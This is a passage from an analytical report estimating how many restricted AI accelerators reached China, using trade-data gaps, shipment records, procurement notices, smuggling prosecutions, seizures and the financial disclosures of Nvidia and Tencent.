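Exporters and importers keep separate records of the same trade, and comparing these "mirror statistics" can sometimes reveal what one side has hidden. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz pointed out this $3.2 billion difference in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026).

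Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction because the two ends of the trade face different laws. A dealer in Malaysia who sends restricted chips to China has a strong reason to conceal them. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized, for example, had been falsely declared as electric components. A Chinese importer does not break Chinese law by evading an American export control, and a truthful declaration makes it easier to clear and resell the goods. Servers smuggled this way would be missing from Malaysia's export figures but appear in China's import figures. Honest trade can also produce gaps, and the possible causes would produce gaps of very different sizes.

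Neither freight costs nor shipping delays can explain much of the gap. Import values normally include transport and insurance, while export values leave them out, but even if these added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would grow only to $0.66 billion. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month over the two years, so goods that left in one period and arrived in the next could explain perhaps a few hundred million dollars.

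Classification is a more serious possibility. Taiwanese and US figures under 8471.80 differ by a factor of nearly four without any suggestion of smuggling, and the Malaysian and Chinese figures differ by a factor of about six. Adding the neighbouring codes on both sides, as in the table above, would test this explanation. Most of the gap would close if Malaysia had recorded the missing servers as parts or other units. If the gap stayed open across all the plausible codes, honest misclassification would become a poor explanation.

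Goods that travel through a third place could also account for a large difference. Malaysia has a substantial server industry. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm, reports that the manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023, and that Super Micro's new capacity there, which began shipping in late 2024, could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If a Chinese company bought ordinary servers from such a factory through Hong Kong, China would record imports of Malaysian origin and Malaysia would record exports to Hong Kong, without anyone breaking a rule. An analyst can look for the missing value in Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, but finding it there wouldn't show that the trade was legal, because smugglers also use Hong Kong.

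Unit values on the Chinese side would help separate ordinary servers from AI servers. An average near $400,000 would point strongly to accelerators, while one near $5,000 would suggest that factories in Johor were selling ordinary servers to Chinese customers. Timing could also help, because a gap due to smuggling might widen once Malaysia introduced permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips in 2025, which gave smugglers a new reason to lie to Malaysian customs.

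CFR, another American think tank, found in a study of China's trade figures that mirror data alone cannot separate the possible causes of a discrepancy. The study leaves Hong Kong out of its comparison because re-exports there make the two sides' records impossible to match. Juniewicz likewise claims only that the pattern is *consistent with* about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling on that scale would explain the figures, but they do not identify any individual restricted chips.

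If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent about 63,000 accelerators, at $407,000 per eight-accelerator server. At the roughly $35,000 per chip that xAI's Colossus cost, it would represent about 91,000.

The gap could also understate smuggling through Malaysia. It excludes chips that both customs offices missed, and a false declaration repeated in both countries' records would produce matching figures. Some Chinese importers may have become less candid after August 2025, when Beijing began to press companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

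### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in early 2025

Taiwan's recorded exports of computer equipment to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from $402 million a year earlier. In March 2023 they were $3.4 million. Lennart Heim, who researches AI computing power, pointed out the surge on 15 April, and news reports soon linked it to smuggling to China.

Which goods the figure covers is unclear. Tom's Hardware describes it as the whole of heading 8471, which would include laptops, but Heim's post, reproduced in the same article, refers to "HS84718", the start of 8471.80. Heim's version fits the numbers better, because $3.4 million in a month would be remarkably low for all the computers Taiwan sent to Malaysia, and Taiwan records much of its trade with the United States under 8471.80. If Heim is right, the figure excludes laptops but might include gaming cards. The original Taiwanese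 table for that month would show which code the figure covers.

Later reports are also unclear about which goods they count. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.74 billion for April and $6.45 billion for the first four months of the year, already more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. It calls the goods GPUs, the type of processor in Nvidia's accelerators, though no six-digit HS code contains only GPUs. It also gives $2.40 billion for exports of "computer systems" in March. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives $1.12 billion for January, which leaves $2.59 billion of the four-month total for February and March together. If GPU imports in March had been $2.40 billion, February's would have fallen to $0.19 billion. The $2.40 billion therefore probably covers a wider group of goods, perhaps all of heading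 8471.

Whichever code is right, the increase was far too large to dismiss as noise. Several explanations predict it equally well.

Malaysia was rapidly building data centres, some for foreign technology companies, and these needed servers. The AI Diffusion Rule, an American regulation due to take effect on 15 May 2025, would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Malaysia, so companies with plans there had a reason to take delivery early. The US government announced two days before that date that it would rescind the rule, too late to affect the March and April figures. The factories in Johor also needed accelerators to mount in servers for customers abroad. Some of the chips may have been bound for China. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia in March to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips because it feared they would be sent on.

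The surge has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between any two of these explanations, but they make different predictions about what should happen next:

| Explanation | Taiwan's exports to Malaysia after May 2025 | Malaysia's own server exports |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in Malaysia | Stay high while construction continues | Little change |
| Buying ahead of the US rule | Fall for some months | Little change |
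| Server assembly in Johor | Stay high | Rise, with declared customers abroad |
| Diversion to China | Stay high until enforcement tightens | Little change in Malaysia's records, more arrivals in China's |

More than one of the explanations in the table can be true at once, and a single government decision can distort the comparison. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its licensing rules on 19 November 2026. Under every explanation in the table, we would expect Taiwan's exports to fall after that date.

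Even a complete record of where the chips went would not show who used them. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home. Customs statistics would correctly record those chips as Malaysian imports, although the engineers were working for a Chinese company. At Colossus's cost per chip, the $6.45 billion of exports in the first four months of 2025 would have paid for about 184,000 accelerators, almost enough for a second Colossus. The monthly totals cannot show whether one company put them all into a single cluster or dozens of companies split them.

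## Shipment records, procurement notices and criminal cases

Monthly customs totals don't identify buyers or sellers, but the individual records behind them often name both. Journalists and researchers have used these records, along with government purchasing notices and court documents, to trace particular chips towards China. Some documents give a serial number, which a manufacturer can match to its own sales, and a few name the organisation that meant to use the chips. These sources cover a small and uneven part of the trade, so they are better evidence about individual buyers than about national totals.

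### What a shipment record contains

A shipment record usually gives the sender (the consignor), the recipient (the consignee), a description of the goods, an HS code, a quantity, a weight and a value. In May 2025, for example, Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. Bloomberg found the record in a commercial database, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The sender described the goods as "storage chassis", the housing of a storage server, but listed them under HS code 8471.50, which is for processing units, and valued them at $264,108 each. That price is far too high for a chassis but about right for a server with Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At that price, the shipment held about 42 units, or some 330 accelerators if each had eight.

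An analyst with only the monthly total for 8471.50 would have seen none of this. Bloomberg also used the recipient's name to identify a data centre in Shanghai.

Access to shipment records varies by country. Data firms sell them for Vietnam, India and Indonesia, among other countries. The United States releases manifests for sea cargo but not for air cargo, although many AI servers travel by air. Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, which handle a large part of the chip trade, generally publish only totals. A sample built from commercial records will therefore contain many shipments through Vietnam and few through Singapore, even if smugglers use both equally.

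The samples are also small. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, searched export data and found six shipments of A100s and H100s bound for two Chinese companies. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total, less than the price of two of the servers Malaysian customs seized in October 2026.

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit research group funded mostly by the US government, published a larger study in September 2026. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, two Hong Kong companies were the main recipients, and one of them traded $8.7 million of chips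 on one day in March 2025. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, it makes up nearly two-thirds of the total.

Some of the most valuable shipments in C4ADS's data had no recorded weight or freight cost, so an analyst couldn't check their value per kilogram. A shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam is weak evidence by itself, because the chips may be going to one of Vietnam's testing factories. An onward shipment to Hong Kong is stronger evidence, because US rules require a licence for it. But a Hong Kong trader is seldom the final user, and a later shipment to the mainland may leave no record that outsiders can buy.

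### Procurement notices

Chinese public bodies often publish their tenders and contract awards, sometimes including the chip model, the price and the intended use. C4ADS examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. Many were small items in large orders for other equipment.

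An earlier fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives some examples. A state research institute for communications technology awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s (a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China) and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. If the 56 chips include those twelve, buyers had requested about a fifth of the total without yet awarding a contract.

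Even a contract award does not prove delivery. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) gives this caveat about its own review of procurement data. A purchase of an A100 in 2025 also does not prove recent smuggling, because a reseller could have imported the chip before the United States restricted it in October 2022 or bought it second-hand inside China.

Larger reviews have found the same pattern of small purchases. Costello (2026), an analyst at the business-intelligence firm WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. Thubron reports that about 500 of the records involved military units seeking Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025, and that many concerned a single server with eight accelerators (*China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*). The Wire China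 found that at least 23 of the Chinese companies Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply institutions with military ties. Those contracts averaged about $250,000, and not all included Nvidia products.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. The review found that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which the United States blacklisted in 2001, had bought two H200s for its management school. The university had also signed five contracts to rent computing power from H200s and other Nvidia chips. Neither the university nor Nvidia answered Reuters' questions.

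Commenting on similar findings elsewhere, Nvidia told The Wire China that a company can join its partner network without receiving any Nvidia products. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, a spokesperson dismissed the idea that China's armed forces would depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". That is a fair point about scale, though it does not address whether the controls work. If all 56 chips in C4ADS's count were H100s in one cluster, they could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in nine months at 40% utilisation, a fortieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

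The developers most likely to attempt a very large run are mostly absent from procurement notices. Private companies such as DeepSeek and ByteDance don't have to publish tenders, so someone searching the notices could find every university's server and still miss a private cluster of 100,000 chips.

### Megaspeed

C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that press reports describe as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed's reported imports in the years to 2025 were worth $4.6 billion, about 340 times as much as the 50 shipments and 2,700 times as much as the institutional purchases.

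C4ADS reports the $4.6 billion as imports into Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed runs data centres, not as an estimate of smuggling. Tom's Hardware describes the whole amount as having gone to China, but outsiders do not know what share, if any, went on there. Even 1% would be $46 million, three times the value of everything C4ADS found in shipment records and procurement notices combined.

The main reason to suspect Megaspeed is that its Malaysian data centres seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed a similar mismatch between the company's imports and its disclosed data-centre capacity, and that Singapore is investigating possible export violations. Chips can be missing from a data centre for lawful reasons, for instance because they are in storage or in another country.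 An audit of serial numbers at every site could show which explanation is right, but no such audit is public.

Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. The Chinese gaming company 7Road originally owned it, and Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, bought it in 2023. C4ADS could not establish who ultimately owns Swiftdata. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its founder, Alice Huang, left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

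### The Super Micro-related case

Criminal investigators can obtain messages, invoices and camera footage that data firms don't sell. In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people connected to a US server manufacturer that press reports identify as Super Micro. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

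Prosecutors allege that the three used a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, as the supposed buyer of servers meant for China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department gives a dollar amount for servers delivered to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million worth went there. News reports often use the $2.5 billion figure for the whole scheme.

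Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The charges against both men remain allegations. An article on a small business site puts Liaw's trial in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

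Super Micro is not a defendant. It says that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme and that it is working with investigators. It has ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two men.

The next table converts the dollar values into approximate numbers of accelerators, assuming a price of $35,000 to $51,000 each. The lower figure is what xAI's Colossus cost per chip, and the higher is the price implied by the servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026, if each server held eight accelerators.

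| Evidence | Value | What the value covers | Approximate accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional purchases, July 2025 to January 2026 | $1.7 million | Contracts, perhaps with some tenders | 56 (counted) |
| 50 shipments, 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million | Exports to Hong Kong and mainland China | 260 to 380 |
| Alleged diversion, April to May 2025 | $510 million | Servers sent to China, according to prosecutors | 10,000 to 15,000 |
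| Company-1's purchases, 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion | All purchases, wherever the servers went | 49,000 to 71,000 |
| Megaspeed's imports to 2025 | $4.6 billion | Imports into Southeast Asia | 90,000 to 131,000 |

The servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks of 2025 were worth 38 times as much as C4ADS's 50 shipments from three years. A few large intermediaries can therefore determine the size of the trade, and an estimate that leaves out one of them may be badly wrong even if it counts the small shipments carefully.

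The case also weakens inspections as evidence. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. If this is true, counting the machines in the warehouse would have wrongly suggested that the servers were still there.

The indictment came about ten months after the alleged deliveries in spring 2025. A developer who installed the servers that June and trained a model on them for 90 days would have finished about six months before the charges became public.

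### Seizures in Malaysia

On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 server units with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The paperwork described them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October, in the same zone, officers seized the 30 servers already mentioned. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs officials believe one syndicate was behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June.

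Customs valued the June servers at 52.9 million ringgit, or about $12.9 million at the exchange rate in the October report. That is roughly $179,000 per unit, less than half the value of each October server, so the June servers may have held fewer or older chips. Officials did not name the chip models or the manufacturer.

Both consignments were bound for another Asian country that officials declined to name. China is a plausible destination, since Malaysia introduced its permits under American pressure to stop chips reaching China, but there is no public confirmation. In both cases, a Malaysian company that facilitated the shipment was helping with the investigation.

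The seizures are good evidence that someone was trying to move AI servers through Malaysia under false descriptions, but those servers don't belong in a count of China's chips because they never reached China.

### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

Reporters found the best-documented case of a recent chip inside China through a loan. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, had offered hardware as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026 gave a serial number for one item. Bloomberg entered it in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology and the model as a GB300 NVL72. This model is a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to ship to China without an American licence.

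Gigabyte said on 30 November that it had traced the serial number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit and said it had obtained the required export permits and a written promise that the rack would not be diverted. The company doesn't know how the rack reached Shanghai. It has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplying the customer if it finds a breach. Gigabyte has not named the customer, but NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that the customer is not one of the seven Southeast Asian firms, including Megaspeed, that Washington had just blacklisted.

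The loan filing placed the rack in Shanghai, the warranty database showed its maker, and Gigabyte's sales records showed the first buyer. These records don't show how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. Nvidia, which had long denied that there was a black market for its products, did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

Bloomberg found that Shanghai Kezhan had disclosed other restricted hardware at the site in the same kind of filing, including a server with Blackwell chips and 32 with H200s. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment, much of it at the same data centre, in Chinese central bank records of financing by companies linked to Alice Huang. Shanghai Shuoyao describes its relationship with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site.

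The smuggling of one rack weighing more than 1,500 kilograms refutes an earlier claim by Nvidia's chief executive that the company's large systems were too big to smuggle. An analyst can infer very little from this case about how many other racks were smuggled. Reporters found this one because its owner needed a loan and filed the servers' serial numbers. A company that paid cash would have had no reason to file them.

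### What the number of cases measures

The number of public cases depends on enforcement as well as smuggling:

*public cases = smuggling schemes × chance of detection × chance that a detected scheme becomes public*

Suppose smugglers run 100 schemes a year, and investigators detect 10% of them and publish every case, so the public sees ten cases. If the government then doubles its effort and detects 20%, the public sees twenty cases with no change in smuggling. If the number of schemes also falls by half, the public sees ten cases, as before.

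The United States has been putting more resources into enforcing its export controls. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security an extra $44 million to combat illicit exports. The administration has asked for 1,077 positions for the 2027 financial year, which would double the export-control workforce. Most investigations take years, so the cases announced in one year partly reflect smuggling and staffing from several years before. A jump in indictments is therefore poor evidence of a recent surge in purchases.

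The dollar amounts in these cases can also overstate how much was smuggled. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concerns three people who allegedly sought controlled chips. One of them ordered 750 servers worth $170 million, according to Gerut, but that order and a later one for 500 failed because of a supplier's compliance checks. An analyst who added the $170 million to a total of smuggled chips would be counting hardware that never left the supplier. In a Florida case, prosecutors said that 400 A100s had reached China but that law enforcement had disrupted two other shipments, including one of 50 H200s.

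The same hardware can also appear in more than one source. The Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. That total may include some of the $510 million in the Super Micro-related indictment, so adding the two could count some hardware twice.

Proven deliveries, with duplicates removed, give a minimum for the amount smuggled. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. The minimum is low compared with estimates of the total. If every server that Company-1 bought had gone to China, and each accelerator counted as one H100, those accelerators would make up only 7% to 11% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses indictments and press investigations as inputs to a model of the total, so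 its estimate depends on assumptions about undiscovered cases.

### From a named buyer to a cluster

No public record described here identifies a cluster assigned to a large training run. The filings on the Yangtze River Delta Project come closest, because they link named companies and specific hardware to one site. Local media say the site was designed for up to 800,000 servers. Bloomberg reports that the planned ratio of processing power to energy would be extremely difficult to achieve with Chinese chips, so the operators may have been counting on foreign ones.

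The records show far less hardware than the plan calls for. At the prices used above, $270 million would buy 5,000 to 8,000 accelerators, or no more than about 1,000 servers. If all were H100s in one cluster, they could perform at most about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months at 40% utilisation, roughly a sixth of the estimate for Grok-3. The site may hold much more, since the records cover only equipment used to raise money. They also don't show whether a fast network connects the servers or whether the owners use them for training, inference or rental.

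American investigators may know more about other sites. According to the indictment in the Super Micro-related case, the defendants exchanged messages about where in China the servers were to go, but the Justice Department's announcement does not include the addresses.

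## What suppliers and buyers disclose

Company accounts cover far more of the trade than shipment records and criminal cases, which describe a few buyers in detail. This is because listed companies must report regularly on their whole business. They also risk lawsuits or fines if they mislead investors. However, each figure they report is a sum of money that combines many products, customers and sites.

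Companies also publish their accounts weeks after each quarter ends. Nvidia published its figures for the quarter to 25 October 2026 on 17 November, and Tencent, the Chinese internet company, published its figures for the quarter to 30 September on 18 November. An accelerator that Nvidia delivered on the first day of its quarter therefore took almost four months to appear in the public figures, and a server that Tencent received on 1 July took about four and a half. A 90-day training run could begin and end within either period.

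The next table lists the main items that give information about chip demand. Outsiders see changes in these items only when the next accounts come out, although some licence notices are published sooner.

| Accounts | Item | What moves it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Revenue by region | Deliveries, and the rule for assigning customers to regions | On delivery |
| Chip supplier | Inventory | Parts for coming products; chips without buyers | Before a sale, or after one falls through |
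| Chip supplier | Purchase commitments | Expected demand from all customers | Months or years before delivery |
| Chip supplier | Customer concentration | Orders from the largest direct customers | On delivery |
| Chip supplier | Write-downs | Blocked or cancelled sales | When the supplier stops expecting a sale |
| Chip supplier | Export-licence notices | Government decisions | Within days, or in the next report |
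| Buyer | Capital spending | Servers, buildings, land | Around delivery |
| Buyer | Prepayments | Shortages and suppliers' terms | Before delivery |
| Buyer | Depreciation | Equipment that is ready for use | After installation |
| Server maker | Contract liabilities | Customers' payments for undelivered goods | Before delivery |

### Inventory, commitments and write-downs

In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) valued its inventory at $31.6 billion, up from $21.4 billion six months earlier. Raw materials tripled to $11.3 billion, probably because Nvidia was stocking parts for Vera Rubin, a new generation of chips it was about to start shipping. Finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion, which suggests that the rise in inventory was not due to trouble selling chips.

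Purchase commitments indicate demand further into the future. Nvidia's commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Most of the latest increase came from memory that Nvidia had agreed to buy over several years. The totals reflect the demand Nvidia expects from all its customers, so it would be very hard to infer one customer's plans from them. Nvidia can also cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders.

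A write-down shows that a company no longer expects to recover what it paid for some of its inventory. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 inventory and purchase obligations, much less than its H20 charge a year earlier. The US government had licensed small shipments to China, but the Chinese government restricted them. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers the next quarter, and by 17 November it had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The write-down therefore reflected what the two governments would allow at the time and was a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers wanted. The $2.4 billion in sales also doesn't show that anyone installed the chips, since many H200s were still in Hong Kong.

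Licence notices are more useful for setting upper limits on chip purchases. Nvidia disclosed that shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20, made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter. That is under $0.9 billion, or at most about 36,000 H200s at $25,000 each. Any Chinese cluster much larger than that would have needed chips from earlier quarters, other suppliers or smugglers.

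### Revenue by region

Suppose a Chinese internet company buys accelerators from Nvidia through a subsidiary in Singapore and installs them in Johor, Malaysia. The sale counts as Singaporean if sales are classified by billing location, Chinese if by the customer's headquarters, and Malaysian if by where the chips are installed. If the company bought the same chips inside servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia's customer would be the manufacturer, and the revenue would probably count as Taiwanese.

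Nvidia used to report revenue by place of billing. In the quarter to October 2025 it switched to the location of its direct customers' headquarters and recalculated earlier years to match, according to a footnote in its latest annual report (*Segment Information* (2026)). Epoch AI gives China's share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue as about 13%, which would be about $17 billion of the $130.5 billion total for the financial year to January 2025. On the new basis, the figure for that year is $25.0 billion. An analyst who compared an old figure with a new one would see Chinese purchases rise by almost half purely because the method changed.

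The new basis better reflects who controls the chips, but it is still misleading. For the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia reported $7.9 billion of revenue from customers based in China, including Hong Kong. Hopper chips shipped to China account for less than $0.9 billion of that, which leaves at least $7 billion. Gaming and workstation products probably explain some of the remainder, but Nvidia's entire non-data-centre business brought in only $7.2 billion of revenue worldwide. Unless Chinese companies bought nearly all of those products, much of the $7 billion must have come from other data-centre equipment, such as networking gear or hardware delivered outside China.

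Chinese companies install chips abroad. Tencent was using A100s and H100s in its overseas operations in late 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*, while a chip shortage limited its growth on the mainland.

Regional revenue can also shift because customers change how they buy. Nvidia's revenue from Taiwanese customers rose from $12.0 billion in the April 2026 quarter to $27.0 billion in the July quarter, while revenue from American customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Foreign companies had very probably begun to buy more of their chips through Taiwanese server makers, since data centres in Taiwan can't have absorbed an extra $15 billion of equipment in three months.

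### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators Nvidia has sold by working back from its revenue:

*chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price*

*Compute revenue* is Nvidia's data-centre revenue minus networking equipment, usually 80% to 85% of the total. The *hardware share*, 95% to 99%, is the fraction left after excluding software and cloud services. Epoch AI estimates each *model's share* mostly from executives' comments to investors and takes the *average price* from press reports and industry analysts.

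In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Epoch AI prices the most common Blackwell product of that time at $33,000 to $42,000, so Nvidia sold between 260,000 and 330,000 of them. If 18% of the $11 billion came from networking equipment, which Epoch AI treats as a rough maximum, the range is 215,000 to 270,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total is about 2% below Huang's, but its Hopper count is about 8% too high and its Blackwell count 15% too low.

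Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwells, counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately. Epoch AI's model gives about 5 million by the same count, and rounding can't explain the difference. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set its Blackwell prices too high, or overlooked sales of cheaper Blackwell versions. It has not resolved the discrepancy.

The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's figures. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which at that price would mean about 5 million chips. Huang's totals also exclude China, so they can't be used to check the estimates for the H800 and H20, which matter most for a count of China's chips.

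In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI assumes steady sales within each reporting period when it converts Nvidia's financial quarters to calendar quarters, so its data would not show a burst of deliveries in a single month. The model has also become harder to extend, because Nvidia began to divide data-centre revenue by type of customer in 2026, and its July filing omits the split between compute and networking that the calculation starts from.

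Estimates can be further off for companies that disclose less. Epoch AI first put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, based largely on what it knew about Amazon's data centres. Amazon then announced that it had about 1.4 million. Among Chinese designers, Cambricon reported the number of units it made and sold in 2025, but the total covers all its products. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts.

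The model counts chips sold but does not break them down by buyer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups all chips bought by mainland Chinese customers into a single category, which excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

### What Tencent has told investors

Capital spending can fall while demand is strong, so a fall does not by itself show that a company is losing interest in AI. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 was 13.0 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier. Management blamed the supply of chips and denied any change of strategy, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Another summary of the same call, iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* (2025), reports that Tencent considered its GPU reserves sufficient for its own needs and was short of chips only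 for its cloud customers.

A year later, Tencent's quarterly capital spending had reached 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times as much. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Tencent's total is about $12.2 billion, which would buy some 350,000 accelerators at Colossus's cost per chip. But it also includes land, office parks and intellectual property, and outsiders don't know how much of the rest went to accelerators.

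Prepayments complicate the timing. Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan that quarter and would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing power, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). That puts the prepayments at 86.0 billion yuan. Tencent included them in its operating cash flow, where companies usually record payments for services, so some of the money may have been for rented capacity. The prepayments may also overlap with capital spending, so adding the two could count some money twice. In Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, calls the payments of the second and third quarters abnormally high and expects prepayments to decline now that the company has secured long-term contracts.

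Cash payments can also lag behind deliveries. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent paid out 20 billion yuan but recorded only 13 billion in capital spending, because it typically had 60 days to pay its suppliers. Cash payments in 2025 therefore partly reflected past deliveries, but by 2026 they were partly for deliveries still to come.

Tencent has said that its prepaid computing power is for improving its Hy models, running its AI agent WorkBuddy, developing AI features for its other products and services, and serving cloud customers. It has not said how much goes to each. WorkBuddy's users consume over 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) a day. Assuming the model performs 40 billion operations (FLOP) per token, that would be 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, enough to keep about 230,000 H100s running around the clock at 20% utilisation. Reusing earlier results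 for repeated text could cut this several-fold, but running models for users (inference) could still account for a large part of Tencent's purchases.

When Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected training to suffer and the next version of the company's model to take longer, but thought Chinese suppliers could fully support inference (Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026)). Mitchell added that the services driving Tencent's cloud revenue could run on Chinese chips, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). If that is right, a surge in Tencent's orders for Chinese accelerators points more to inference than to a large training run, and its access to foreign chips matters more for training.

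### Depreciation and contract liabilities

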